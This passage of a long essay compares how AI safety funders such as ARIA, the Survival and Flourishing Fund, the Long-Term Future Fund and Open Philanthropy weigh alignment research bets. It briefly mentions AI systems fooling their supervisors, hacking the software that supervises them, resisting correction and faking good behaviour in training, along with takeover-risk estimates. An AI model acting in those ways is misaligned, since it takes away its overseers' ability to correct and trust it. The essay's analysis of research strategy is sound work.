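ARIA planned to give its largest single award, £18m or nearly a third of the budget, to one non-profit organisation to develop the machine-learning part of the gatekeeper. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page, up to five teams had 3.5 months of funding to write full proposals. ARIA cancelled the competition in November 2025, shortly before it closed.

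Dalrymple explains why in an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Every leading model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected. He had come to think companies would soon develop many of the abilities the gatekeeper needed without ARIA's help, which made a dedicated team worth much less. He told colleagues they would "more likely than not" pick no team. ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they didn't just stop, and the chief executive agreed to stop. The £18m went to the programme's mathematical tools instead.

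"More likely than not" is the closest ARIA comes to giving a probability, and it describes a funding decision rather than the chance that the research works. The reasoning behind it is sound, and is the same as the counterfactual argument for discounting a grant when another funder would have paid for the work. Many funders would have found it hard to cancel their largest award so late, but the cancellation removed the project that was supposed to refute the second sceptical claim, that provably safe AI can't compete. Companies may well build AI that is good at proofs without using it to restrain their own products.

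A second assumption failed soon afterwards. The applications work was meant to show companies a safer way to offer AI than an open-ended chat service. This made sense only if companies might keep the most dangerous models off the open market, a hypothesis that ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page now describes as falsified by the speed of AI progress. A gatekeeper can't restrain people who can get an equally powerful model elsewhere. ARIA dropped a planned call for applications in physical systems such as power grids and shifted its focus to cybersecurity. Dalrymple became a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped to run the programme from before its launch, took over as director.

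### From gatekeepers to resilience

The second thesis, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* of May 2026, changes the main aim from a timely international consensus on gatekeepers to societal resilience. Ammann judges that such a consensus has become less likely, but gives no probability for it, then or now. The programme is building open-source tools with which large numbers of AI agents can write software, hardware designs and scientific models, with proofs that each meets its specification. Ammann expects this to make critical systems much harder to attack and to let organisations use AI where mistakes have serious consequences.

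She puts the benefits at hundreds of millions of pounds a year in areas such as grid balancing, supply chains and clinical trials. Dalrymple had used the same figure when choosing applications in 2024, so the economic target has hardly changed. The case that the programme would help prevent catastrophe has changed much more. In 2024, success was supposed to let the world replace a very dangerous kind of AI with a much safer one. A verified firewall might still help contain a rogue AI or keep a power station running during an attack, but neither thesis includes an estimate of how much that would lower the risk of extinction.

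Ammann says the programme's own demonstrations are only part of the case. She hopes that the tools will become cheap enough for others to build on, and that working examples will change what engineers and regulators believe is achievable. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027, and she expects its most important applications to come later, from other people. She may be right, but in that case the programme's counterfactual impact will be very hard to measure.

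The current work is easier to assess. In May 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026) call for cybersecurity projects offered £20m to test whether AI can make formally verified cyber defence practical at scale. There is already some evidence that it can. A DARPA programme produced verified software that withstood determined attacks on real vehicles, including a manned helicopter. The obstacle has been the labour required. Verifying the 9,300 lines of seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years, or roughly 340 lines per person per year. In a 2025 benchmark, ordinary language models given only a specification produced verified programs for 82% of tasks in Dafny, a language designed for verification, and 27% in Lean, a more general proof language.

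ARIA has since chosen eight projects, with £22m between them. Their targets range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. The call is designed for teams to work in eight-week cycles, with six weeks to build and verify a component, one week for an independent red team to attack it, and one to review the results and choose the next target. The call remains open on a rolling basis, with £2.5m to £3.5m for each new team. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* listing gave a deadline of 31 October 2026, and ARIA has not yet announced dates for the following round.

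These cycles give the programme a success event that people can observe within months, which the 2024 plan lacked. The event is a verified component surviving the red team's attempts to break it. After a few rounds, ARIA could publish the share of components that survived and use it to forecast results in later rounds.

The call's estimate of impact is much less useful. ARIA estimates that cyberattacks cost the world several trillion pounds a year and that 30–40% of this comes from attacks on code alone, without tricks such as phishing. A robust solution would therefore be worth at least £1 trillion a year. At that rate, bringing the solution forward by one hour is worth £114m, more than five times the call's total funding. The same calculation would justify almost any project in cyber defence, so it can't show that formal methods deserve the money more than, say, replacing old software.

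### What a proof leaves out

Much of the outside doubt about guaranteed-safe AI is about whether proofs will hold in the real world. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026), a paper on the security of AI agents, points out that a proof covers a particular property of a particular model, under stated assumptions, and helps only if the deployed system matches the one in the proof. The paper doesn't count this against formal methods, which it values for making their limits open to inspection. For a funder, though, the programme could fail if any of these conditions isn't met.

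ARIA accepts much of this. In its cybersecurity call, it warns that a specification may be incomplete and that real attackers may find routes the designers left out, so it funds a red team. Such omissions can greatly increase the overall risk. Suppose a proof limits the chance of harm to 0.01% if the world model is right. If there is a 2% chance that the model omits something important, and the chance of harm is then 10%, the overall risk is about 0.2%, roughly twenty times the proven bound. Most of that risk comes from possible omissions in the model, so improving the model would reduce it far more than improving the proof.

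Cooperation in Dalrymple's game can survive fairly large errors of this kind. With his figures for a successful programme, it remains stable until the accident risk from safe design reaches about 24%, forty times his assumption of 0.6%. With the more pessimistic perception of 13 years and 6% of the value, the limit is about 7%. To refute his theory of change, critics who expect proofs to miss things would need to argue that the real risk is far higher than 0.6%, or that the other players would believe it is.

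The AI helpers are another weak point because they could help write a subtly wrong model of, for example, a power grid. A proof checker will catch a false proof but not an error in the model. Human auditors are supposed to catch those errors, but they will have to read a great deal of mathematics written at machine speed. Ammann lists the AI's reliability among her open questions, including whether leading models will stay "reasonably steerable through 2030". The chance that formal methods succeed therefore depends partly on ordinary alignment work, and an estimate that treated the two as independent would be wrong.

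The programme could also do harm if it succeeds. Dalrymple wrote in 2024 that the machine-learning work would "substantially facilitate AI misuse", because a method for making AI obey any specification would also work for a bad one, so he planned tight security and an oversight board. ARIA cancelled the award for that work, but in the 2025 interview he hoped that AI companies would use the open-source tools to train their next models in formal reasoning, which he called a win for both sides. If this also speeds up AI in general, a full expected-value estimate would have to subtract the resulting harm.

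### Testing an idea and choosing between ideas

ARIA's case does poorly on the four tests for a common scale, though ARIA was not trying to compare alignment agendas. The case names several success events but gives no probability for any of them, and the most important one changed between 2024 and 2026. Most of its impact figures are in pounds per year, while the risk of catastrophe appears only as an assumption in the game.

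Safeguarded AI covers formal methods and, to a small extent, agent foundations, but not human enhancement or brain emulation. ARIA's *Funded projects* page lists a completed project by Vanessa Kosoy on the theory of learning agents. Kosoy's mathematics deals with uncertainty that can't be expressed as a single probability, and Dalrymple's thesis notes that she and a co-author had independently found much the same structure that he wanted for world models. A grant for agent foundations may therefore have made formal methods more valuable, which is a problem for any ranking that scores the two separately.

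ARIA could reasonably reply that a programme director's job is to test a neglected idea. Dalrymple argued in 2024 that very little research was going into quantitative guarantees because most people assumed they were impossible or impractical. Any probability he gave would have been a guess, and a few years of work could replace it with evidence. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, an essay written for ARIA, says of how far AI can extend formal methods, "We intend to find out." Some philanthropists defend hits-based giving, in which a few great successes make up for many failures, on similar grounds. A director who thinks this way needn't worry that experts in the 2025 survey ranked formal verification 54th out of 76 research areas. Britain's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) was also already covering the obvious alternative, work of direct use to policymakers, which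 left ARIA free to fund basic research that might prove useful in three to ten years.

That is a good defence of funding some neglected research, and the decisions of 2025 show that ARIA does act on what it learns. But it applies just as well to other neglected ideas. Emulation researchers could also say that most people dismiss their field too early and that £59m would settle some important questions. To choose between the two programmes, somebody would have to estimate what researchers might learn from each and how much it would matter.

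Rough estimates would have helped even within the programme. If Dalrymple had put the chance of an international agreement on gatekeepers at 2% in 2024, and Ammann had put it at 0.2% in 2026, readers could see that the original route had lost nine tenths of its value and ask whether resilience makes up the difference. In its published account, ARIA explains why tools and cybersecurity are now a better use of the money than the original plan, but doesn't consider whether, after such a fall, the £18m would have done more good outside the programme.

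## Funders and reviewers who compare bets without publishing a ranking

Most funders of alignment research choose among competing applications, unlike Safeguarded AI, which began with one idea and a budget to test it. Some of these funders use quite elaborate calculations to choose. They publish the grants but keep nearly all of the calculations private.

### How the S-process divides a budget

The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommends grants to Jaan Tallinn, who helped to build Skype and is now one of the largest donors to AI safety. Its method is the S-process, short for "simulation process". As the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) describes it, evaluators called recommenders enter numbers into a program that works out who gets what. A round goes roughly like this:

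1. Each recommender draws marginal value curves for the applications. A curve shows how much good one more dollar would do once the applicant already has a given amount. Three settings fix it: the value of the first dollar, the amount at which more money becomes useless, and how the line bends in between.
2. Tallinn draws similar curves for the recommenders, showing how much he values letting each one direct the next dollar.
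3. The program releases the budget in small slices, of perhaps $1,000. Each slice goes to the recommender whom Tallinn's curves currently favour, and then to the application that this recommender's curves rate highest.
4. The program moves along both curves, which makes that recommender and that applicant slightly less attractive, and releases the next slice.
5. The recommenders vote on which applications to discuss, argue about them and change their curves. The program recalculates until the last meeting.
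6. Tallinn makes final adjustments.

Suppose Tallinn values two recommenders, Ann and Bob, equally, so each directs half of a $160,000 budget. Every curve falls in a straight line to zero at $200,000. The figures are invented.

| Applicant | Ann's value for the first dollar | Bob's value for the first dollar | Grant if they take turns | Grant if the program averages their curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
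| Formal verification | 10 | 0 | $80,000 | $44,700 |
| Agent foundations | 0 | 10 | $80,000 | $44,700 |
| Safety tests | 6 | 6 | $0 | $70,600 |

Ann funds verification until it has $80,000, which uses up her half of the budget. At that point, another dollar there would be worth 6 to her, the same as the first dollar for safety tests. Bob does the same with agent foundations. Safety tests get nothing, although Ann and Bob both like them and their average value is the highest of the three applicants.

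The fund designed its system to generally favour projects that at least one recommender is excited about over projects that all of them are excited about (*SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2025). This is probably a good rule for unusual research, because a panel average would tend to drop every agenda that most experts consider hopeless. But it also means that one person's mistake can get a project funded. Since 2024, the fund has hedged against this by including a simulated panel member whose curves are the average of everyone else's (*SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2024). This "synthetic mean recommender" accounted for $3.58 million of the $34.33 million that the fund recommended in 2025.

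Only the ratios between a recommender's numbers matter, so the program would make the same grants if Ann multiplied all of hers by seven. Her 10 and Bob's 10 can represent different amounts of good, so recommenders in the S-process don't have to agree on a unit of impact. But Ann still has to put a proof, a theorem and a safety test on one scale. Her curves record the result as marginal values, the form a funder needs, but don't record her reasons. A first-dollar value of 10 could mean an even chance of a modest benefit or one chance in ten thousand of an enormous one.

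### What can be read from the grants

The 2025 round had six recommenders in the Main Track, three in a Freedom Track concerned with concentrations of power, and three in a Fairness Track. All twelve could evaluate any eligible application. The table shows five of the recommendations, in thousands of dollars.

| Recipient | Main | Freedom | Fairness | Synthetic mean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
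| MIRI | 46 | 1,561 | 0 | 0 | 1,607 |
| FAR AI | 63 | 10 | 170 | 676 | 919 |
| Ovelle Bio | 559 | 0 | 0 | 108 | 667 |
| Eisenstat Research Program | 251 | 195 | 0 | 147 | 593 |
| Topos Institute | 7 | 211 | 0 | 2 | 220 |

MIRI got 97% of its money from the three people in the Freedom Track. FAR AI, a research non-profit, got 74% from the synthetic mean, which suggests broad but moderate support. The two organizations look like real versions of the hypothetical verification and safety-test applicants.

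The small figures are harder to interpret. Once the Freedom Track had met most of MIRI's needs, every recommender placed less value on giving it another dollar, so a zero from the synthetic mean doesn't show that the panel thought poorly of MIRI. Two of the six Main Track recommenders, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, also lead MIRI, and a conflict of interest may have kept them from supporting it. $1.39 million of MIRI's total was a matching pledge, payable only if other donors gave too. The algorithm gave a boost to applicants who accepted such pledges.

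The round included all four families of bets, though emulation only barely. About $1.5 million, or 4% of the total, went to the Agent Foundations Field Network, the Eisenstat programme, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory and the researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell, mostly for agent foundations. The Topos Institute develops the kind of mathematical modelling tools that formal methods need. Foresight Institute, which promotes brain emulation among several other technologies, got $175,000 for general support. Ovelle Bio works on making human eggs from stem cells, which could eventually allow the repeated embryo selection that some advocates of human enhancement want. Ovelle Bio was the only recommendation in the round that the fund marked with two asterisks, meaning that at least two recommenders wished to disown the grant publicly.

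These amounts depend on who applied, how much they asked for and how much money they already had, so they don't rank the agendas. MIRI's recommendation rose from $54,000 in 2024 to $1,607,000 in 2025, which doesn't show that its work became thirty times as valuable. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, an outside tally of the 89 recipients, puts 86% of the money in AI but doesn't break that share down by agenda.

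*Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) provides better evidence. To help other donors, the fund used the recommenders' curves to simulate how an extra $5 million or $15 million would have been distributed. MIRI received seven times as much as Topos in the real round, but of the next $5 million it would get $30,000 and Topos $70,000. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), which tests the abilities of AI models, would get $220,000 of the first $5 million and another $990,000 of the following $10 million. These figures matter much more than the original grants to a donor with money to give now. But they are still amounts of money, so a reader can't tell from them whether the last dollar to Topos does slightly more good than the last dollar to MIRI or ten times as much.

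Answering that would require the recommenders' curves, which the fund keeps private. Each recommender may publish their own, as long as they protect applicants' privacy and the anonymity of colleagues who asked for it. One complete set of curves from a well-informed recommender would be closer to a common scale than almost anything now in print.

Since 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund has judged human enhancement in a separate round, so comparisons within its Main Track no longer include it. The new round has its own recommenders and $2–4 million, while the Main Track has $10–20 million. Specialists can now compare enhancement projects with one another, which should improve those decisions, but neither panel has to weigh enhancement against formal methods or agent foundations. The fund made that tradeoff when it set the two budgets, before it had seen the applications, and it gives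 no reason for the ratio.

### Scores that only need to clear a bar

The Long-Term Future Fund made smaller grants at an earlier stage, often to support one person for a few months. According to EA Funds, which ran it, it made more than 820 grants totaling just under $35 million between 2017 and its closure in 2026.

One fund manager led the review of each application and scored it from −5 to +5, and other managers could add their own scores. The fund approved the grant if the average passed a threshold. *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?*, published in August 2023, gives the threshold as 2.9. It had been between 2.0 and 2.5 in earlier years, and the fund raised it because applications had improved while donations had fallen.

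Averaging scores favors projects that managers agree on. If three managers give a project 5, 2 and 1, the mean is about 2.7, which is below the 2.9 threshold even though one manager thinks the project could hardly be better. Under the S-process, that manager could have funded it. But averaging also lets a manager who expects a project to do harm pull its mean down with a negative score. A recommender in the S-process can only decline to fund the project and try to talk the others out of it.

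The managers generally used the scores to estimate how likely a grant was to clear the threshold, rather than its cost-effectiveness, and they took little trouble over the exact score of an obvious yes or no. This is a sensible use of time with 878 applications to read in a year, but it makes the scores nearly useless for comparing agendas, because a 4.5 and a 3.5 might both mean "clearly fund".

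To show donors what their money would buy, the fund ranked its recent applications by score, added up their costs from the top and invented projects typical of each budget level. With a budget of $1 million for six months, it would fund a physics student's four-month move into AI safety, at $7,500. It would give $85,000 to a computer scientist who wanted to switch to agent foundations only if its budget reached $7.5 million. This difference does not necessarily reflect a low opinion of agent foundations, because the fund scored each person and project together and stressed how much the person mattered. The fictional computer scientist had already received a grant to learn machine-learning safety, without substantial results.

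In the published cut-offs, a threshold of 2.5 corresponded to spending about $5 million in six months, and 2.0 to about $7.5 million. Projects worth about $2.5 million therefore scored between the two, so a small disagreement about scores could determine whether a large share of applicants got funding.

In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, a former chair cites payout reports and a grants database as the record of what the fund achieved. The fund also published lightly disguised examples of close decisions, as in *The Grant Decision Boundary*, but kept the real scores private. Publishing them would have told hundreds of individuals, some of them students, how good a bet their funders thought they were. That is a better reason for secrecy than any that applies to comparing whole agendas.

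Much of the fund's remaining money is going through a new platform, Lightcone Commons. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the outgoing managers write that the platform runs on the S-process, which has already distributed over $100 million, and that its first round should give away $15–25 million. They also write that evaluators submit a list of projects in order of priority. If they submit only that, the new version of the S-process collects less information than the old one.

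### Open Philanthropy's two arguments and one verdict

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, explained its riskier grants in two essays by its co-founder Holden Karnofsky. One of them, *Hits-based Giving* (2016), argues that a few enormous successes can make up for many failures. Its examples include the Rockefeller Foundation's support for the crop research behind the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick's funding of the research that led to the contraceptive pill. A funder who insists on strong evidence or expert agreement will tend to miss such chances, because by the time the evidence exists, other people are usually funding the work. The ARM Fund, a smaller AI safety fund, makes the same case in *Our grantmaking process* and compares itself to a venture capital firm.

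The argument is a good reason not to reject a project just because it has a 95% chance of failure, but it doesn't help a funder choose between two such projects. Agent foundations, embryo editing and brain emulation could all be hits, but so could many ideas that don't deserve funding.

In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), Karnofsky proposes putting significant money behind each worldview that seems plausible, even if a strict calculation would give everything to one of them. He defines a worldview as a set of highly debatable beliefs that favours one kind of giving, such as the belief that animals matter nearly as much as people. His reasons are that returns diminish as more money goes into a field, that working in several fields builds knowledge a funder may need later, and that people with different worldviews would have agreed to share if they had bargained before knowing who would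 control the money.

Karnofsky was thinking of whole causes, but the idea also applies to alignment. A funder who can't decide whether Soares is right about the sharp left turn could reserve 30% of the budget for agendas that would still work after one, give 70% to the others, and rank the projects within each pot. The funder would then never have to compare a theorem with a safety test. Choosing the 30% would still be difficult, but it may be easier than comparing all the projects because it depends on one question about AI rather than on dozens of estimates about projects.

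Open Philanthropy has also produced a rare public verdict by a funder on a theoretical agenda. In 2017 Daniel Dewey, then its programme officer for AI risk, wrote a personal assessment, *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*, which covers much of what people now call agent foundations. He thought well of MIRI's staff but noted that few AI researchers supported the approach. He gave about a 25% chance that the work would apply to real advanced AI and about a 75% chance that other research looked more promising, especially training AI to reason by learning from people, and he put a question mark beside both figures.

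His candour was useful because it gave critics specific numbers to dispute. But the second number, his 75% confidence that the rival approach is better than MIRI's, doesn't settle where the money should go. Suppose that if he is right, the rival approach is worth 2 and MIRI's is worth 1, and that if he is wrong, the rival is worth 1 and MIRI's is worth 10. The rival's expected value is then 1.75 and MIRI's is 3.25, even though the rival is probably better. To turn his verdict into a funding decision, Dewey would have needed to estimate how much better each approach would be if it were the better one. Later that year Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, influenced by an outside machine-learning researcher's very positive review of one of MIRI's theoretical results.

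In February 2025 Open Philanthropy invited proposals for technical safety research, planning to spend about $40 million over five months across 21 research areas. Most areas involved experiments on language models, such as trying to break their safeguards or studying whether they fake good behaviour in training. The list included some theory and an area for new "moonshots" for aligning superintelligence, but not human enhancement or brain emulation. The invitation described what good work in each area would look like but did not estimate the relative value of success in different areas. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, which opened that July with £15 million, also invited work from a wide range of disciplines, including complexity theory, game theory and cognitive science, without favouring one.

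The newest arguments from funders are mostly about timing. EA Funds has replaced the Long-Term Future Fund with a Transformative AI Fund, and expects a surge in donations from people who have grown rich from AI. It thinks the field has too few organisations to use that money well, so small grants to new ones are urgent. It cites Coefficient Giving's decision to raise its 2026 commitment to charities recommended by GiveWell from $175 million to $1 billion, partly to create opportunities for later donors. This argument compares spending now with spending later. It applies equally to a new theory group and a new testing company, so funders can't use it to choose between them.

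### How much a spread of bets can replace a comparison

Most of these methods rest on a portfolio argument that a funder should support several agendas, because nobody knows which will work and the first million pounds in a neglected field usually does more good than the hundredth. The counterargument is that diminishing returns make comparison necessary. Money is best allocated when the last pound does equal good in every field, and a funder can't find that allocation without estimating how much good the last pound does in each.

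Both sides are right, and a simple model shows how much the reply matters. Suppose the good an agenda does grows with the square root of its funding, so quadrupling the funding doubles the good. A funder has £100 million for two agendas, A and B.

| The same sum spent on A does | Best split between A and B | Good lost by splitting evenly |
|---|---|---|
| as much good as on B | £50m and £50m | none |
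| 2 times as much | £80m and £20m | 5% |
| 10 times as much | £99m and £1m | 23% |

Funders can have a good reason to split their money evenly between two agendas without comparing them. If A is twice as good as B, an even split loses only 5% of the possible benefit, which may well be less than a careful comparison would cost. Even if B is worthless, the loss is 29%.

The defence of an even split weakens as the number of agendas grows. With ten agendas of which only one is any good, an even split loses 68%. Funders have closer to a hundred to consider, most of them probably far from equal. They have to exclude nearly all of them before they spread any money, and that means comparing agendas, even if they don't call it that.

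The model also assumes that the first pound is the most useful, which isn't true of every agenda. A fiftieth of the cost of mapping a mouse brain might buy better microscopes, or it might pay for a fiftieth of the map, which nobody could use. When an agenda needs a minimum amount of funding to be useful, spreading money thinly can be the worst policy.

AE Studio, a software consultancy with about 150 staff, has gone further than most in acting on the portfolio argument. It began in 2016, planning to invest its profits in brain–computer interfaces that might make people capable enough to solve problems such as alignment. In late 2023 it shifted to technical alignment research because it had come to expect advanced AI sooner. It had compared human enhancement with direct work on AI and moved its own money accordingly, but it published no estimate of the value of either.

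Its new strategy was to try many neglected ideas. The reasoning is the same as for Soares's hundred unrelated agendas. If each approach has a 1% chance of being crucial, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 approaches is, and a more than 99% chance with 1,000. It invited outsiders to add to its first list of ten ideas, which included studying how brains produce empathy, using AI to speed up work on brain–computer interfaces, and helping to scale up provably safe designs.

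The argument depends heavily on the 1% chance assigned to each approach. AE Studio describes the true chance as very small but not zero, and at one in ten thousand, 100 approaches have only a 1% chance of including a crucial one. The argument also depends on the approaches failing independently. If there is an even chance that a single obstacle, such as the sharp left turn, defeats every approach, no number of attempts can raise the overall chance of success above 50%. A crucial approach can also go unnoticed if the person who tries it gives up after three months.

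Returns diminish here as well. The first attempt adds one percentage point to the chance of having a crucial approach on the list, and the hundredth adds 0.37 percentage points, because an earlier attempt has probably already supplied one. AE Studio calls its model highly simplified and uses it only to justify exploring. The model works for that purpose because it shows that a field with thousands of researchers and a few popular methods is probably neglecting something, but someone still has to choose which neglected idea to try.

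### Reviewers who describe the field

Donors who don't want to read hundreds of papers have relied on a few people to read them. From 2016 to 2021, a writer using the name Larks published an annual review of AI safety research and the organisations behind it. Larks read a large part of each year's output, commented on individual papers, and checked each organisation's budget and reserves, since a group that can already cover years of spending has less use for a donation.

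Larks finished with a choice of where to donate but, in several of the reviews, left only the reasoning in plain text and printed the choice in a simple letter-substitution cipher so that readers could reach their own conclusions first. Anyone could decode it in seconds. The precaution makes sense for a reviewer whose opinion might otherwise direct a good deal of other people's money. The encoded text named the chosen organisations but did not estimate how much better they were than the others.

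The closest current equivalent is the *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, a project of the consultancy Arb Research. It covers work from December 2024 to November 2025 and organises about 800 links by research agenda. Entries include a theory of change, a rough number of people working on the agenda, recent papers and known criticisms. The reviewers spent about two hours on each entry and say they are not specialists in most of the agendas.

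They also tag each agenda with the problems it would help to solve if it succeeded, using a list of 13 that Dalrymple drew up in 2023. Some of the counts are:

| Problem | Agendas that address it |
|---|---|
| Goals learned in training fail in new situations | 29 |
| A superintelligence can fool its human supervisors | 26 |
| Human values are fragile and hard to specify | 24 |
| A superintelligence can hack the software that supervises it | 13 |
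| An AI has reasons to resist correction | 6 |
| Somebody else deploys an unsafe superintelligence first | 3 |
| Saving the world may take plans too complex for people to check | 0 |

Some problems at the bottom of this table may be neglected, but a low count alone doesn't establish that. The last problem lies largely outside the review's scope, as does much of the work on stopping unsafe deployment, which is a matter of policy. The counts also give a large programme and a lone researcher equal weight. Most importantly for a funder, the counts depend on the condition "if it succeeded", and the review gives no chance of success for any agenda, so a count of 29 doesn't show whether those agendas are likely to succeed.

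Like Soares's pass marks, the tags give no credit for research that clarifies problems without solving them. When an earlier edition listed Alex Altair's agent foundations work, he asked the reviewers to remove one of the problems from his entry. He explained that his research was mostly not meant to solve the problems on the list, and that he hoped to make them clearer so that other agendas could solve or avoid them.

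The review covers the four families unevenly. Guaranteed-safe AI has an entry listing five papers or posts for the year. Agent foundations has an entry listing ten, and several related theories, such as natural abstractions, have their own entries. Human enhancement and brain emulation have no entries. The closest to either is an entry on the brain circuits behind human social instincts, research that aims to build similar instincts into AI. The review omits both families because it defines its subject as technical work on AI systems, but a donor who treated the list as complete would miss them.

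Paper counts don't measure how promising an agenda is either. Attempts to provoke bad behaviour from current models have 57 outputs, more than eleven times as many as guaranteed-safe AI, largely because such a test takes weeks while building a verified world model takes years. The reviewers admit that they mostly capture work that is already easy to write up.

A commenter on the 2025 review pointed out that the entry on AE Studio's neglected approaches linked correctly to three papers but gave them invented titles. The entry also listed a critique, "The 'Alignment Bonus' is a Dangerous Mirage", that had an obvious placeholder as its web address and did not seem to exist. The commenter suspected that a language model had produced the titles and the critique and that nobody had checked them. The reviewers said they had written the review themselves and had noted the specific ways in which they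 used language models. One bad entry doesn't discredit 800 links, but this one came to light because AE Studio knew its own papers. An agenda with few active researchers might have nobody to notice such errors, so anyone using the review to make a grant should open the links first.

Some of the criticisms are about tractability, but they are given with little support. An earlier edition quoted Adam Gleave of FAR AI as unconvinced that the ambitious versions of guaranteed-safe AI were tractable. A reader asked the reviewers to delete the remark because it gave no reasons. Deleting it would have left donors with even less information about the chance of success, though the remark is hard to use without a number.

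Official reviews are more cautious still. In April 2025, more than a hundred researchers and officials from several countries met in Singapore and produced the *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. It sorts technical research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling them after deployment. It lists topics under each, including formal verification, but doesn't rank them. A ranking would have put some participants' own field last, and fewer people would probably have signed the document.

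## Whether different bets can share one measure of success

Ranking alignment agendas requires a single measure of success, and people disagree about whether one exists. The argument that it does starts with a shared claim: everyone who seeks money for alignment research eventually says the work will make a catastrophe less likely. A funder can therefore ask both a mathematician who studies embedded agency and a biologist who wants to edit embryos how much their success would lower the risk, even though their work is completely different. djbinder's estimate for brain emulation shows that it is at least possible to give an answer in points of risk.

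The opposing argument is that researchers aim at different results, such as a verified controller, a theorem, a cleverer researcher or a running emulation. Outsiders could check whether any of these had been achieved, but not whether it lowered the risk of catastrophe, because history runs only once and most of the dispute is about how the result would lower the risk. Suppose two people agree that researchers have a 30% chance of finding a good theory of embedded agency, but one thinks the theory would cut the risk by 5 percentage points and the other thinks 0.01. Their expected values are 1.5 and 0.003 percentage points, which differ by a factor of 500.

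People can disagree even about what counts as success for a single technique. In *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (2023), Sammy Martin describes two standards for saying that an alignment technique works well enough. The stricter one requires it to keep working however intelligent the AI becomes, while the looser one requires it to work only on an AI capable enough to reduce the danger from other AIs, perhaps by strengthening cyberdefence or doing alignment research. A technique might have a 2% chance of meeting the stricter standard and a 20% chance of meeting the looser one, so an expert who says 2% and another who says 20% may not disagree.

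The objection is right about where the disagreement lies, but that is a reason to publish the steps behind each estimate rather than give up the shared unit. If the first person writes "30%, then 5 points", the second can replace the 5 and keep the 30%. *We need breadth first AI safety plans*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends setting out the main possible futures before detailing any of them, because the earliest branches carry the most probability. It praises a report by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher that considers four futures and the conditions for a good outcome in each. According to the post, they prefer "Off Switch and Halt" because it depends on the fewest conditions and has several ways of succeeding. Counting conditions is a useful start but can mislead, because five independent conditions that are each 95% likely have a 77% chance of all holding, while two that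 are each 50% likely have a 25% chance.

### An order that depends on timing

Some of the disagreement disappears once estimates are conditional on how soon AGI arrives. The figures below are invented, and the two bets cost the same.

| Cut in catastrophe risk | AGI arrives early | AGI arrives late |
|---|---|---|
| Formal methods | 0.2 points | 0.2 points |
| Human enhancement | 0 points | 1 point |

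If AGI arrives early, enhancement is worth nothing because the enhanced children will still be at school. If *p* is the probability of early arrival, enhancement has an expected value of 1 − *p* points, while formal methods are worth 0.2 points either way. A funder should therefore prefer enhancement if they put *p* below 80%, and formal methods if they put it higher. Enhancement is worth 0.3 points when *p* is 70%, for example, and 0.1 when *p* is 90%.

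These two funders agree about every figure in the table, but a published ranking would be wrong for one of them. Both could use the table, and either could work out a new ranking from it after changing their mind about timing.

The 80% threshold depends on the values entered. Formal methods also need time, since engineers have to build the tools and companies have to adopt them. If early arrival reduces the value of formal methods to 0.05 points, enhancement remains the better bet until the chance of early arrival reaches 94%.

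### Difficulty and political will

Besides timing, it also matters how hard alignment turns out to be, which is what Martin's scale describes. The scale expands on a suggestion by Chris Olah of Anthropic that alignment research gradually makes good outcomes more likely by dealing with harder and harder scenarios. Each level corresponds to the technique that would be enough to align an AI capable of transforming the world.

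| Level | What would be enough |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary training, because the AI does the sensible version of what people ask |
| 2–3 | Careful training on human feedback, with AI-written feedback added at level 3 |
| 4–6 | Better ways to supervise AI, with help from other AIs and eventually from tools that inspect its internal workings |
| 7 | Experiments on dangerous systems that people can still contain |
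| 8 | Theory that predicts how an AI will behave before anyone builds it |
| 9 | A new kind of AI to replace deep learning |
| 10 | Nothing, because alignment is impossible |

From level 8 onwards, Martin assumes that Soares's sharp left turn happens, so experiments come too late or are too dangerous. Agent foundations would be most valuable there. Formal methods are harder to place. A gatekeeper of the kind Dalrymple proposed might help at several of the middle levels by restraining an ordinary neural network, while an AI built from verified parts would belong at level 9. Human enhancement and emulation don't appear on the scale because they change who does the research rather than which technique is enough. They would presumably matter most at levels 8 and 9, where today's researchers are most likely to fail.

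To turn the scale into expected values, a funder would need a probability for each level and an estimate of what each bet achieves at that level. Martin supplies neither. The levels also only rank difficulty, and Martin guesses that there are big jumps between 5 and 6 and between 7 and 8, so a funder can't average the level numbers.

Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sorts futures by political will instead:

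- **Plan A:** strong international cooperation allows about ten years of heavy investment in safety and a slow, controlled transition to powerful AI.
- **Plan B:** the US government secures one to three years for safety work.
- **Plan C:** the leading AI company has a lead of two to nine months and spends it on the problem.
- **Plan D:** a small team inside a mostly uninterested company does what it can with limited computing power.
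- **Plan E:** almost nobody makes an effort, so the main task is to create more political will.

The estimated risk of an AI takeover ranges from 7% under Plan A to 75% under Plan E. On those figures, moving one percentage point of probability from Plan E to Plan A cuts the risk by 0.68 percentage points, more than three times the value of the formal-methods bet in the timing example. How strongly this supports political work depends on the resources needed to move that percentage point. Greenblatt weighs how likely and how dangerous each situation is, and concludes that most effort should go into improving Plans C and D.

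The lead times also matter a great deal for slow bets. Even Plan A's ten years are at most half of the 20 to 25 that an enhanced embryo needs to become a researcher. That would be too short for an embryo programme that starts when the plan does, though it might be long enough for treatments that work on adults. Somebody who expects Plan C should value enhancement and emulation at almost nothing, and should value formal methods mainly for tools that exist before the company's few months of lead time begin.

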